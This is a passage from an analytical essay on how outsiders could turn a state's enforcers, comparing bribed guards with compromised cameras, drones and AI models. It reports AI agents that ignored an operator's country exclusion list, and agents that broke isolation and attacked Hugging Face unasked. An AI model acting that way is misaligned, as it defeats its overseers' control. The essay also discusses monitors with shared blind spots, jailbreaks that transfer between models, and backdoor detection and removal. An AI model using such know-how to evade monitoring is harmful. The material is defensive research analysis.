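The comparison changes if he can afford larger bribes. His chance of getting 6,000 guards rises from about 2 percent when 59 percent are willing to accept to about 98 percent when 61 percent are. If a bribe of $20,000 persuades 61 percent, he can be almost sure of success for $122 million. One attempt on the machines costs $5 million but fails 70 percent of the time. Four attempts would cost $20 million and have a 76 percent chance of at least one success, if they were independent and the failures did not alert the owner.

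The share of machines the flaw affects also matters. If the outsider needed 90 percent of the machines, a flaw that affected 80 percent would not be enough by itself, however cheap it was.

Real guards don't decide independently, as the cascade of surrenders in Afghanistan showed. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a crisis, and each guard accepts with probability 0.9 in a crisis and 0.15 otherwise. The average probability is still 0.3. But about 9,000 guards accept in a crisis, so the outsider's overall chance of reaching 6,000 is 20 percent, compared with almost nothing if guards decided independently. That is not far below his chance with the machines.

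A cascade also lowers the cost per person, because guards who follow their neighbours need no bribe. Human enforcers can therefore collapse suddenly and at a low average cost, as machines with a shared flaw can. But a cascade requires events to favour the outsider first, whereas he may be able to exploit a software flaw while the government is still secure.

### Keeping access until it is needed

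An outsider who finds a flaw today may want to use it next year. Suppose the owner has a 10 percent chance each month of fixing it, perhaps by accident in a routine update. After six months, the flaw has a 53 percent chance of still being there. The expected cost per machine in the original example rises from $2,500 to about $4,700 after six months and about $8,900 after a year.

Some intruders seem to keep access for months. TrendAI traced a tool used against Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product common in companies and governments, to two compromised computers. The computers first appeared six months before anyone publicly disclosed the relevant flaw. The intruders may have known of a flaw that early, but the computers may instead have been their own test machines.

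AI may shorten this period. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) uses "half-day" for an exploit whose flaw is still unknown to the software's maker but lies in software that AI models are searching intensively. The buyer has to assume that someone else will find the flaw soon, but can't know how long the exploit will keep working. Cheaper discovery lowers *F* but also makes access harder to keep, so it could raise or lower the cost per machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

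Access is worth most to an attacker when owners are slow to install security fixes. In August 2026 someone used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program through two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools, according to figures from the security company GreyNoise cited in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026). They ran on a cheap model whose files are publicly available.

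Bribed people are also hard to keep in place. They may change jobs or retire, and an informer usually expects regular payment.

### Discovery and rehearsal

Each person the outsider approaches may report him. If each approach has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, he has a 37 percent chance of making 100 approaches without exposure and less than a 1 percent chance of making 500. Bribing 6,000 guards in secret is therefore close to impossible. The Taliban could approach thousands of men only because exposure hardly mattered, since the government already knew what they were doing and could not rescue the garrisons.

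One break-in may be enough to compromise a whole fleet of machines, but each use of that access can still reveal it, as with SolarWinds. The owner might add AI monitors to detect intruders, but more copies of the same monitor have limited value. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows mathematically that monitors built on the same model share a blind spot, so an attack that one misses is likely to get past the rest.

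Rehearsing on a machine of the same make also saves the outsider money. Suppose $1 million of the $5 million pays for finding and testing the exploit, and he spends the other $4 million only if the test succeeds. If the test is always accurate and the chance of success is 25 percent, his expected spending falls to $2 million and the cost per machine to $1,000.

In the print-server attack, the agents first built a test laboratory and wrote their exploits there. They broke into the first real victim less than four hours after starting from nothing. But they ignored their operator's instruction to avoid a list of 28 countries, so an outsider who delegates an attack to AI agents may have a principal-agent problem of his own.

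### The argument over uniform systems

Computer security experts have argued for more than twenty years about whether an organisation is safer when its machines are all alike. They call a population of near-identical systems a *monoculture*, after the farming of a single crop. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that the dominance of Microsoft's Windows had made society's computers vulnerable to the same attacks at the same time. Worms such as Slammer spread fast because so many computers had the same flaw.

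Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare machine helps when the first breaks down at random, but it is useless against an attack that works on both. They recommended using more than one kind of computer and operating system, so that no single attack could disable them all. A 2004 Freedom to Tinker blog post on the economics of the problem calls the extra risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". Popular products attract more attackers, and infections spread between them more easily.

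Critics objected that diversity is expensive and gives defenders more to protect. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) noted that staff who add a second operating system have to watch for flaws in both. Bradner (2004) accepted that if an organisation used ten vendors with no shared code, one flaw would put only about a tenth of its machines at risk, but he thought it would be almost impossible to find more than three suitable vendors.

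Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 report, later agreed with much of this criticism. He argued that experts can make one system much safer than less skilled staff can make two. Two systems also provide little diversity, and an intruder who needs only one way in can attack the weaker system.

The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop that Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, two Cornell computer scientists, held to assess the plan. They separated three kinds of attack:

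- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one careful configuration for everybody.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, because the same error is on every machine.
- Trust attacks exploit the access that one machine gives to another. Diversity can make these worse, because an intruder who gets into the weakest machine may be able to reach the others from it.

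The workshop report recommended going ahead with uniform software but adding artificial diversity, for example by having each computer arrange its memory differently. An exploit that relies on something being at a particular place in memory will then usually fail. Birman and Schneider (2009) defend the same combination in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*.

When artificial diversity defeats an exploit, the program often crashes instead of coming under the attacker's control. That could prevent an outsider from aiming a drone, but a crash is still enough for an outsider who only needs a camera to stop working. The Air Force report warns that this defence only turns attacks into outages, and that military command depends on systems staying available.

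The dispute is easier to settle once we know how many machines the outsider needs. Suppose a government can afford to protect one system well enough that an outsider has a 10 percent chance of compromising it. If it spreads the same money over four systems, he has a 25 percent chance with each. Each of the four has a quarter of the fleet's machines, and a successful attack turns 80 percent of them, so he needs three successes to turn 60 percent of the fleet. The table assumes that he attacks every system.

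| What the government buys | Chance that he turns some machines | Chance that he turns 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One well-protected system | 10% | 10% |
| Four independent systems, each less protected | 68% | 5% |
| Four independent systems, each as well protected as the one | 34% | 0.4% |
| Four less protected systems that all share one flaw | 25% | 25% |

Diversity thus makes it harder to disable most of a state's machines but easier to disable one. An outsider planning a burglary, who wants to blind one camera at one gate, benefits if the government uses four brands, provided he can choose a gate with the weakest one. Someone planning a coup, who has to disable most of a country's drones, would prefer a single brand. Diversity also stops protecting the state if the four systems only appear to be independent. In ACM Queue, Geer later acknowledged that there are advantages both to making computers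 all alike and to making them all different.

### Whether different suppliers share flaws

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a few AI models now support services in many sectors, and that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways.

Models from different companies may not behave independently. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. It is unknown whether this is also true of police or military systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors. It warns that if one model writes, defends and tests a piece of software, the model may overlook the same flaw each time.

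*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many different attacks it takes to compromise every model in a group. Each attack was text that made a model comply with a harmful request. For eight models from five developers, an attacker needed 5.4 attacks on average, so some attacks already worked on more than one model. The number fell to 4.1 after the models had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

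In a group of six models, five from the same family, the number fell from 3.3 to 1.7 over the same two rounds of training. These are upper estimates, because the search may have missed attacks that would have worked on more models at once.

Testing each model separately would have missed much of this change. In a group of ten small models, shared training lowered the average model's resistance to attack by 5 percent but lowered the number of attacks needed to compromise most of the group by 15 percent. A government that buys from four suppliers would therefore need to test whether one attack works on all four and ask which models each supplier used for training. The researchers tested refusals in language models, not cameras or drones, and assumed an attacker with access to the models' internal workings.

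Imperfect diversity can still be useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI agents based on different models wrote 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, using three programming languages. On a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

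Ron and colleagues then grouped the versions in threes and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. These errors were accidental, but an attacker would look for cases in which two of the three fail together. Voting also requires several programs to judge the same case. Three cameras running different models could vote on who is at a gate, but three drones patrolling different districts could not check one another.

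## Who can still turn a state's enforcers

Even a cheap attack on a fleet of drones is no use to an outsider who lacks the skill or access to carry it out. The Taliban talked many garrisons into surrendering because they knew the commanders' families and could send village elders to negotiate. Those contacts would not have helped them forge the signature on a drone's software update.

### What each kind of outsider brings

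| Outsider | What it brings | Routes through people | Routes through machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels | Relatives among the enforcers, local knowledge, some cash | Negotiated surrenders, appeals to soldiers, informers | Badly secured cameras, decoys, a sympathetic technician |
| Neighbouring states | Agents, a shared language, troops near the border | Officers recruited years ahead, calls to commanders during an invasion | Jamming and false navigation signals, bribed insiders, some hacking |
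| Criminals | Money, insiders, markets for stolen logins | Bribes to guards, police and contractors | Bought logins and exploits |
| Advanced cyber powers | Secret exploits, laboratories, patience, often influence over suppliers | Well-paid informers and officials | Almost every route, including tampered equipment and updates |

Some outsiders fit more than one row. Russia, for example, is both Ukraine's neighbour and an advanced cyber power. Outsiders can also trade with each other. Criminals usually need enforcers to fail only briefly, perhaps while a truck passes one gate, but they can sell a stolen login to rebels who want much more.

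A cyber power can prepare its attack at home. Scientific American suggests that Israel could have bought the same camera models that Iran uses and hired researchers to find flaws nobody else knew about. A cyber power can also time a cyberattack to support its troops. According to Uren, American cyber operations caused a blackout during the raid that captured Maduro.

### The argument that automation favours a few states

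Suppose a government has 50,000 police officers, and one in 200 has a close relative in a rebel movement. The movement can then approach about 250 officers through family. If machines run by a staff of 500 replace the officers, the movement can expect only two or three of the staff to be relatives. If only 20 of the staff can change the whole fleet, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them is a relative.

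A neighbouring state loses less, because its agents can identify those 20 people or help someone get hired. But sharing a language helps little if the machines come from a distant country and their engineers live there. A cyber power can attack from abroad without knowing any of the staff. On this argument, automation shifts power from rebels and neighbours to a few states with advanced hackers.

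The argument assumes that governments protect their machines well and that hacking skill remains scarce. It also gives every contact equal weight, though one cousin with access to the build server might help the rebels more than 250 cousins in the police.

### Iran's hackers in the 2026 war

The opening of the war seemed to support the argument. Israel and the United States exploited Tehran's cameras and phone networks. Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) reported on 2 March that Iran's hacking groups, by contrast, had failed to play a meaningful role. Analysts took their silence as a sign of how far Iran's abilities had declined.

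Iran's poor results are only limited evidence that weaker outsiders would have no chance. Iran had far more resources than most rebel movements, and its hackers had got into at least one Israeli street camera the year before. But the war was only two days old when Bloomberg published its report, and American and Israeli bombing and Iran's own internet shutdown may have kept some of its hackers from working.

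Iranian hackers were active again by the summer. The US National Security Agency's list *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* includes a July 2026 warning that hackers affiliated with Iran had exploited programmable logic controllers, small computers that run industrial machinery, across critical American infrastructure. In October Nextgov reported that officials suspected Iran of a series of cyberattacks on freezers at military bases. These attacks turned no enforcers, because controllers and freezers do not watch, guard or use force. But the attacks do suggest that Iran's problem in March was partly timing.

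The stronger side also had trouble with timing. Uren thinks its advantage in cyberspace lasted only a few hours, and argues that a more effective cyber campaign makes the victim more likely to take drastic measures such as shutting down the internet.

### Cheap attacks by weaker groups

Hamas hacked Israeli cameras before its attack of 7 October 2023, according to Scientific American. Iranian exiles leaked footage from Evin prison in 2021. In 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that Iraqi insurgents had used $26 software to intercept unencrypted live video from American Predator drones.

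Many cameras are easier to get into than a state's closed network. Some show their video to anyone who finds them online, and others still have the manufacturer's default password. In 2019 the researcher Paul Marrapese found serious flaws in millions of cameras and other home devices. Dozens of brands sold them, but a few Chinese manufacturers built them with shared software. Matt Brown, another researcher, found more than 150 number-plate readers broadcasting openly that should have been on private networks.

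Rebels can also combine hacking with human contacts. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, a small group opposed to Belarus's ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, said they had copied large amounts of data from the interior ministry. They worked with a group of former police officers, who could no longer let rebels into a building but could explain how the ministry's systems work and which files matter.

In all these cases the outsiders copied information, and none made a machine attack a target they chose. The Iraqi insurgents, for example, could watch the Predators' video but could not fly the aircraft. Weak groups can therefore still use some machines to spy on the state. The argument that only a few cyber powers can turn a state's machines is stronger when the outsider needs to control a well-protected fleet.

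### How AI changes the skill required

AI is making the scarce skill of writing exploits more common. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. If the trend continued, models would have reached the same level by about November.

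The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more flaws, but they were also spending much more on the search. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

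The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But according to the technology journalist Tom Quinn, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Enforcement systems may be harder targets than the ones in these tests.

A large group of AI agents has already carried out a real break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated during a test in July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not asked them to attack it. A rebel movement could not easily copy this, because some of the agents ran on an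 unreleased model and OpenAI supplied the computers. It would also have trouble making such agents follow its plan.

AI companies now decide who gets some of the strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to limit its Astra model's hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If such limits hold, they favour AI companies, their partners and the governments that can pressure those companies. But the limits may not hold for long. The agents that attacked print servers around the world in August ran on a cheap public model. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned that month that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

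So far, criminals seem to use AI mainly to do familiar things faster. According to figures Uren cites from the security company CrowdStrike, intruders now take about half an hour on average to move from where they first break in to another part of a network, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. He attributes only part of the change to AI and thinks basic measures such as stronger login checks still work.

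Rebels and criminals who already have an insider may gain the most from AI. The worker in São Paulo had access but needed instructions from thieves who understood the payment system. A police contractor with a similar login might now get much of the equivalent help from an AI model. AI gives less help to an outsider with no way into the private network, no copy of the equipment and no idea which camera matters.

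### What the December cryptography statement leaves open

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They had already told the US government, and they are withholding their methods.

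How much a weakness in cryptography helps an outsider turn machines depends on which kind is weak. Weak encryption could let him read a government's messages, while weak signatures could let him forge the maker's approval of an update without stealing the key or bribing anyone. Requiring three of five people to sign would not stop him if he could forge all their signatures.

The statement does not specify an algorithm or mention update signatures, so it is unclear whether those signatures are affected. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the New York Times reported that the weakness is in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography and that an attacker would not need a quantum computer. Elliptic curves are used for both encryption and signatures, and many devices use them to check updates. But there are many curves,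 and a flaw in one does not necessarily affect the others.

Other clues are also inconclusive. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that on 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop accepting one kind of elliptic-curve key from the authorities that vouch for websites. Those authorities use their keys to sign certificates, so the change may reflect a worry about forged signatures, or only caution. The NSA has told operators of national security systems to re-sign software and update firmware. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that these steps would be the same without the new discoveries, and that completing everything on the NSA's list will take months to years.

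Old machines would be the hardest to protect if signatures turned out to be weak. If the program that checks signatures sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, the owner may be unable to replace a broken method. The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

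The discovery supports the view that power is gathering in a few places, since two American companies and their government learned of it first. But others may find the same weaknesses, and the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs."

AI can also expose a weak cryptographic method before anyone depends on it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature method that no working system relied on. Cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at codebreaking at an ideal time, while the world is still choosing its new standards.

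### Proving that software is safe

AI is also reducing the work needed for some defences. One is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking each step of the proof. This used to take years of expert work. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude wrote machine-checked security proofs for 123 software libraries. Such a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

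Suppose a police camera uses 200 libraries, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that lets an intruder take over. The chance of at least one such flaw is 87 percent. If proofs eliminated the risk in 123 of the libraries, the chance would fall to 54 percent, so the camera would still probably have a flaw that an outsider could use.

Real proofs protect less than this, because each covers only the property it proves. A proof that a program has no memory errors would not stop a thief with a valid login, or detect poisoned training data or a malicious update that a bribed signer approved. As proofs make exploits harder to find, outsiders have more reason to target insiders and suppliers. That would favour criminals, neighbouring states and supplier countries over an outsider whose main strength is finding flaws in code.

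### What a population loses

Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd limit what a ruler can do. A movement that faces machines can't persuade them to refuse. It can still try to win over operators and engineers, organise a strike by maintenance workers or pressure foreign suppliers. But it would need to reach a small group whom the ruler can pay well and watch closely.

It could also ask a cyber power for help, but that country will have its own aims. There is no public sign that Israel's access to the cameras watching Iran's protests protected the protesters. Two months later, in its own war, Israel used what it had learned about the Basij militia.

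Replacing human enforcers with machines could also protect an elected government. A rich neighbour can bribe the government's officers, and a general can turn against it without any bribe, as Challe did in Algiers. Machines cannot be bribed and have no political ambitions. Honest elections also give citizens a safer way to remove a government than persuading soldiers to desert it.

How much each kind of government gains depends on how often its soldiers would have changed sides. The table gives invented chances that an outsider turns most of the enforcers in a crisis:

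| Enforcers | Popular elected government | Hated dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 5% | 40% |
| Badly protected machines | 10% | 10% |
| Well-protected machines | 2% | 2% |

Replacing soldiers with badly protected machines makes the elected government less safe and the dictatorship much safer. Good protection lowers the elected government's risk by 3 percentage points and the dictatorship's by 38. A hacker can exploit a software flaw just as easily whether the public supports or opposes the government.

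The table probably exaggerates how closely soldiers follow public opinion. Many Afghan soldiers surrendered because they expected the Taliban to win, whether or not they wanted that outcome. An elected government with underpaid officers and a rich enemy might face a risk much higher than 5 percent, and would then gain more from machines.

An elected government's soldiers can defend it against their own commanders, as French conscripts did during the Algiers putsch. A fleet of drones would have obeyed whoever held valid credentials, unless its designers had built it to refuse unlawful orders. An elected government that replaces its soldiers with drones would therefore need to divide control of the fleet, so that one disloyal commander could not use all of it against the government.

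## Recovery: purging people, rolling back and retraining machines

To recover from the turning of an enforcer, whether a colonel or a camera network, a government must detect the compromise, find out how far it has spread, isolate the affected people or machines, replace them, and restore trust in the rest.

| Job | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Tip-offs, intercepted messages, leaks of plans that only a few people knew | Scans of software and models, odd network traffic |
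| Establish the spread | Trace the suspect's contacts and the people he appointed | List every machine with the same file, key or training data |
| Isolate | Suspend or arrest him | Disconnect one machine or the whole fleet |
| Replace | Promote and train someone else | Put clean software on the same hardware |
| Restore trust | Trials, vetting and time | Repeated tests, outside inspection |

The hardest part of recovery is usually telling the guilty from the innocent when the enforcers are people, and often making sure that the replacement software is clean when they are machines.

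### Ukraine's two purges

Ukraine has had to purge its security service, the SBU, twice in a decade. When President Viktor Yanukovych fled to Russia in 2014, the head of the SBU and four senior officers went with him. They reportedly stole or destroyed data on 22,000 officers and informants (Davies, *Counterintelligence and Escalation from Hybrid to Total War in the Russo-Ukrainian Conflict*). The authorities then arrested more than 200 officers, including the counterintelligence chief, and had to rebuild almost the entire agency.

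Eight years later, prosecutors also found alleged Russian agents in the rebuilt SBU. The agency arrested the head of its anti-terrorist centre in Kherson, who had apparently given the Russians maps of minefields. General Andriy Naumov, who had run the SBU's internal investigations, left the country just before the invasion. On 17 July 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky suspended the SBU's head, Ivan Bakanov, citing the large number of staff suspected of treason. According to The Business Standard, Zelensky said investigators had opened 651 cases of alleged treason and collaboration against people in law enforcement and the prosecutor's office. Davies points out that Ukraine had to investigate its agencies while they were fighting a war.

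The search has continued since. By August 2025 the SBU's military counterintelligence department had uncovered 207 Russian agents, 52 of them serving soldiers, and courts had sentenced 44 people to between 12 and 15 years, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Secret Service Uncovers 52 Russian Agents in Armed Forces*. The SBU's later statement, *68 enemy agents uncovered within Defence Forces*, raised the number inside the armed forces to 68. One of them commanded a special forces unit and leaked the routes of raids behind Russian lines. Investigators arrested him only in the autumn of 2024, so either the 2022 investigations missed him or Russia recruited him afterwards.

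These figures come from the SBU itself and exclude anyone it has not caught. They still show that a purge of people is never finished, because the outsider can keep recruiting.

Mistakes in a purge can be fatal. In March 2022 Denys Kirieiev, a member of Ukraine's delegation to talks with Russia, died while SBU officers were trying to arrest him as a Russian spy, according to a presidential adviser. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said he was one of its own officers. A source close to the military told Reuters he had been supplying valuable information about Russia's invasion plans.

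### Iran's arrests after June 2025

Iran searched much more widely after its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. Guilbert (2025) reports for Euronews that police set up more than 1,000 checkpoints and said in August that they had detained about 21,000 people. According to RFE/RL's *Iran Reports 21,000 Arrests During June War With Israel*, police accused 2,774 foreigners of spying and suspected another 261 people of espionage, together about 14 percent of the total. Iran's judiciary chief had earlier reported only about 2,000 arrests and said that investigators had cleared many of those people.

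Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International reported that the detainees included dissidents, journalists and human rights defenders. By mid-August, Iran had executed at least seven people for spying for Israel. One was a nuclear scientist whom the authorities had arrested more than a year before, so the wartime arrests played no part in catching him.

On the day the next war began, New Lines Magazine's *Why the US-Israel Intelligence Campaign Matters Even More Than Bombs* (2026) suggested that Iran's mass arrests had caught innocent people and asked which Israeli agents they had missed. If the anonymous accounts of the strike on Ali Khamenei are right, they missed at least one important informer. Iran also kept using Tehran's traffic cameras after lawmakers had complained that Israel controlled them, and arresting people could not stop that leak.

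### Why most of the accused may be innocent

Suppose a force of 10,000 officers includes 100 traitors, and a loyalty test is right 95 percent of the time for traitors and loyal officers alike. The test would catch 95 traitors but also accuse 495 of the 9,900 loyal officers. About five in six of the 590 accused would be innocent, and five traitors would keep their jobs.

A second test of the 590 suspects, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about 90 traitors and 25 innocent officers under suspicion. But two tests often share a bias. For example, an officer's interviewer and the neighbour who informs on him may both distrust him because of his ethnicity.

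The problem gets worse when traitors are rarer. If only one soldier in 10,000 is a traitor, the same test accuses about 500 innocent soldiers for each traitor it catches. Screening everyone is then close to useless, and investigators need specific evidence, such as the covert communication devices they seized from the Ukrainian special forces commander.

The same arithmetic applies to a scanner that looks for backdoors in models, but a false alarm does much less harm because engineers can retest or discard the suspect model, and nobody goes to prison. They also need to scan each model only once, however many identical copies the fleet contains.

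### Stalin's purge of the Red Army

Joseph Stalin's purge of 1937 and 1938 shows how much a search for traitors can damage an army. Roughly 35,000 officers were dismissed or arrested, and three of the army's five marshals died. A secret court convicted one of them, Mikhail Tukhachevsky, of plotting with Germany and had him shot. Soviet authorities cleared him in 1957.

In November 1939 the Soviet Union attacked Finland, a far smaller country, and took more than three months to force it to give up territory. About 127,000 Soviet soldiers died or went missing, compared with about 26,000 Finnish dead. Inexperienced commanders repeatedly ordered frontal attacks, and many officers were afraid to act without orders.

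The purge removed many experienced commanders just as the army needed more of them, but it was not the only cause. The army was growing so quickly that it would have lacked experienced officers anyway, and it had planned for a short campaign. A Soviet force under Georgy Zhukov had beaten the Japanese in Mongolia a few months earlier, so the purge had not made every part of the army incompetent.

The army could undo part of the damage from Stalin's purge by reinstating officers who had not been killed. By 1940 it had reinstated about a third of those it had removed. One of them, Konstantin Rokossovsky, had spent more than two years in prison and later became one of the Soviet Union's most successful commanders against Germany.

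### Revoking keys and restoring old software

For machines, the right remedy depends on what the outsider compromised.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What the owner needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key revocation | Trust in a stolen signing key | Another key that the thief does not have | The thief has already installed malicious software |
| Rollback | Altered software or an altered model | A saved version from before the compromise | The compromise is older than every saved version |
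| Retraining | A poisoned model | Clean data and a clean starting model | Some of the poison remains in either one |
| Unlearning | One particular backdoor | Knowledge of the trigger, or a method that works without it | The model has other backdoors |

Key revocation means telling each machine to stop trusting a particular key. The instruction needs a valid signature, or an outsider could revoke the maker's good keys. Makers can prepare by putting a second public key in each machine and storing the matching secret key offline. Without this backup key, technicians may have to visit the machines. If 50 technicians each repair 20 cameras a day, they will need ten days to repair a fleet of 10,000.

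*Rollback* means returning a machine or model to an earlier version believed to be sound. It is quick if that version exists, but the owner has to know when the compromise began. A SolarWinds customer who restored a copy of Orion saved in April 2020 could have restored the backdoor too. Cameras that check version numbers will reject an old program, so the maker has to sign it again under a new number, preferably after fixing its known flaws.

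An owner can also restore clean software routinely, without waiting to detect a compromise. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an Apple cloud service that continually replaces its computing environments, so an insider's changes disappear at the next refresh. Replacement doesn't help if the stored original is compromised.

Retraining a model takes longer than restoring a file, and the training data may be poisoned. If the owner keeps training the suspect model on clean data instead of starting again, the backdoor may remain, as it did in *Malice in Agentland*.

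### What TrojAI found about detection

The largest public test of backdoor detection is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2019. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. Research teams wrote programs to decide whether a finished model contained a backdoor, or trojan in the report's terminology. NIST then ran these detectors on models that the teams had never seen, using computers cut off from the internet. A government that buys a model without seeing how the supplier trained it is in a similar position to these teams.

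The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has similar ones for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor can become too faint to find. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model give a suspicious answer. It needs much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

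The table shows the best trigger-inversion score in selected rounds. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Models tested | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Text sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
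| Agents in a simple simulated world | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Network security models | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is only limited reassurance. NIST made the test models by fine-tuning existing ones, because training from scratch cost too much, and Reese and colleagues say that having the clean original makes detection significantly easier. The backdoors also worked at least 95 percent of the time. When evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, some did much worse, at worst no better than guessing. An outsider with many chances to use a trigger could therefore choose a less reliable backdoor to avoid detection.

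Detectors tuned to one group of models often failed on another, even when both groups classified images. They also raised false alarms about "natural trojans", accidental weaknesses that behave like backdoors. For example, a model might learn from its training photographs that cows always stand on grass. These false alarms may still be useful, since an outsider can exploit the weaknesses.

### Removing a backdoor without ruining the model

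TrojAI added removal to its goals in 2022. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. They judged each method by a measure they call fidelity:

(share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

A method that lowers the attack's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and the model's accuracy from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

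One method lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks on street-sign classifiers to 7 percent, while the backdoored models kept 96 percent accuracy on ordinary images. But its designers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors. It also corrects the model's internal signals only while the model runs, so the backdoor remains in the model's file.

Language models were much harder to repair. The table compares three entries from TrojAI's language-model removal round. Performance is the backdoored models' average score on a four-option multiple-choice exam, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

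| Entry | Trigger still works | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% |
| Second-highest fidelity | 59% | 53% |
| Largest reduction in attacks | 41% | 25% |

The entry that did most to stop the attacks left models that performed no better than guessing. An owner would have done better to discard them and start from a clean original.

TrojAI did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or agents that act on their own. Its report calls the largest language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs and triggers to search.

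### Since "Sleeper Agents"

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a paper from January 2024. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models hidden behaviours, some of which survived the usual safety training. Training against attempts to provoke bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise the trigger for its hidden behaviour more precisely.

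Later work makes the outlook less bleak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a Microsoft scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But a scanner that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean models would still have about an even chance of raising no false alarms in a sample that small. The review also reports that simple detectors could predict from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on TrojAI's scale.

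Investigators may be able to find clues about a backdoor without triggering it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, although none of them activated the backdoor.

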